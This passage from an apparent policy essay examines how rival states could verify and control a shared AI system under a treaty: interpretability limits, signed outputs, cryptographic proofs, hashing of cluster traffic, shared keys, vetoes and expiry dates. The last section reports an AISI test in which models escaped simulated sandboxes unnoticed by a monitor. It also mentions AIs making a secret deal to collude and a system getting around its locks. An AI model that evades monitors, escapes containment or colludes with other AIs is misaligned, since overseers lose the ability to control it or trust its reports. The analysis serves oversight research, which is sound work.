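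Interpretability researchers study the activity inside the network. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has shifted away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are useful enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

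This is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a company. A company benefits from a tool that catches some bad intentions, because each discovery lets it fix something. A state about to hand over its security needs to know that no bad intentions remain, which probably requires something close to the full explanation that both teams have stopped prioritising. The state would also need access to the model's internal activity, and its treaty partner may fear that this access would let the state copy the model.

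A partner might also have secretly made the system loyal to that partner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment in the company's own models as low, but a rival state would want to check for itself.

### The running system

A party could show inspectors the agreed system and then use a different one. An enclave could prevent this by signing each output to confirm which model produced it. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither offers such guarantees through its main service for running AI models.

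*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses traces of a model's internal activity to check that an answer came from the intended model, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The basic method detects a substitute that behaves substantially differently from the original, so it might miss one that differs only in rare situations. It also assumes that the original was trained correctly.

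*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares these methods by whom users must trust. Enclaves are fast but require trust in the chipmaker. Cryptographic proofs avoid this but need much more computation. A third method, having several operators repeat the same calculation, works if at least one of them is honest. This suits rival states, because each could run its own copy and compare the outputs. If the outputs differed, a referee could find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the section that contains it, which would take about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. But both states would see every question, so neither could use the system in private.

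Inspectors would also want to know that nothing else was running in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving an AI cluster. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but can later demand the data behind any of them for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Optical splitters let the owner see everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust.

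Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device wouldn't stop secret calculations, but it would make the results hard to get out. It works only if somebody guards the building against hidden connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checking every use of a model requires extensive access and tight security, and predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon.

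### Keeping the mandate after the checks

Even if a system passes every check, a party that later gains control of it could retrain it and rewrite its mandate. This creates a commitment problem, because no state can credibly promise that it will respect the mandate once it has both the power and a reason to break it. Shared keys, mutual vetoes and expiry dates each help in a different way.

With shared keys, as in Intelsat for AGI, no party can run or change the system alone. Trask and colleagues' pilot is a small example, since code ran in the enclave only if both parties approved it. The host's one extra power was to switch the enclave off. That matters little in a test, but the host of a treaty system could use it to end enforcement. Keys also protect the model only while it is locked. Once the parties unlock it, it runs on chips in the host's building, and a host that managed to extract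 it from them would no longer need the others' keys.

A mutual veto lets each party block changes to the mandate, and perhaps individual actions too. Vetoes over actions are dangerous in an emergency. If a rogue AI needs six hours to spread beyond reach and one government takes 12 to consent, the response comes too late even though nobody has refused. The parties could authorise certain reversible actions in advance, such as cutting a data centre's power for two days, and keep the veto for everything else. A false alarm could then trigger those actions before anyone could object. Vetoes over changes to the mandate can, over time, leave it outdated. If new algorithms make the treaty's definition of dangerous AI obsolete, a state secretly exploiting the gap can block the update.

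An expiry date protects against a captured system as well as a badly written mandate, but only if the other parties can enforce it from outside. Whoever controls the system could delete a date written into its instructions. The hardware could be designed to stop working unless every party renewed its key, but each renewal would then give every party another chance to veto the system. If two states have to renew every year, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing each time, the system has only a 36 percent chance of surviving ten renewals. Renewing every five years raises its chance of lasting the decade to 81 percent, but a captured system could then run for up to five years.

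All these arrangements guard against one party taking over the system by making it easier for any one party to stop it. The parties therefore have to weigh the risk of a captured system against the risk of having no protection. They also have to hope that the system can't get around the locks itself.

### Using AI to check AI

People can't read everything a fast and very capable system does, so they would need help from other AIs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one frontier AI to monitor another is already typical. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. A state that relied on such monitors would be trusting one of its partner's AIs to report on another. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the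 developer and test whether the monitors cover all internal uses, would detect a rogue system, and can be trusted.

Models are also becoming harder to monitor. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The tested version lacked its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

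How serious this is for a treaty depends on how capable the checker has to be. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 80 and the treaty system is at 90. If a checker at 70 is good enough, the parties can use a passively safe one. If the checker has to be at 85, the parties must first make sure it is aligned, which is the problem they wanted it to solve. They could work upward in small steps, with people checking a weak AI that helps them check a stronger one. But errors would accumulate, so four steps that are each 95 percent reliable would be only 81 percent reliable together.

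Each of the two states could also use its own AI to check the system. If each AI misses 20 percent of serious flaws, and they miss them independently, only 4 percent get past both. But AIs with similar training may miss the same flaws. They might also collude, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the two countries' AIs make a secret deal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also mentions the little-explored possibility of training AI systems to follow international agreements. States would have to find out whether that training had worked before relying on such a system as a checker.
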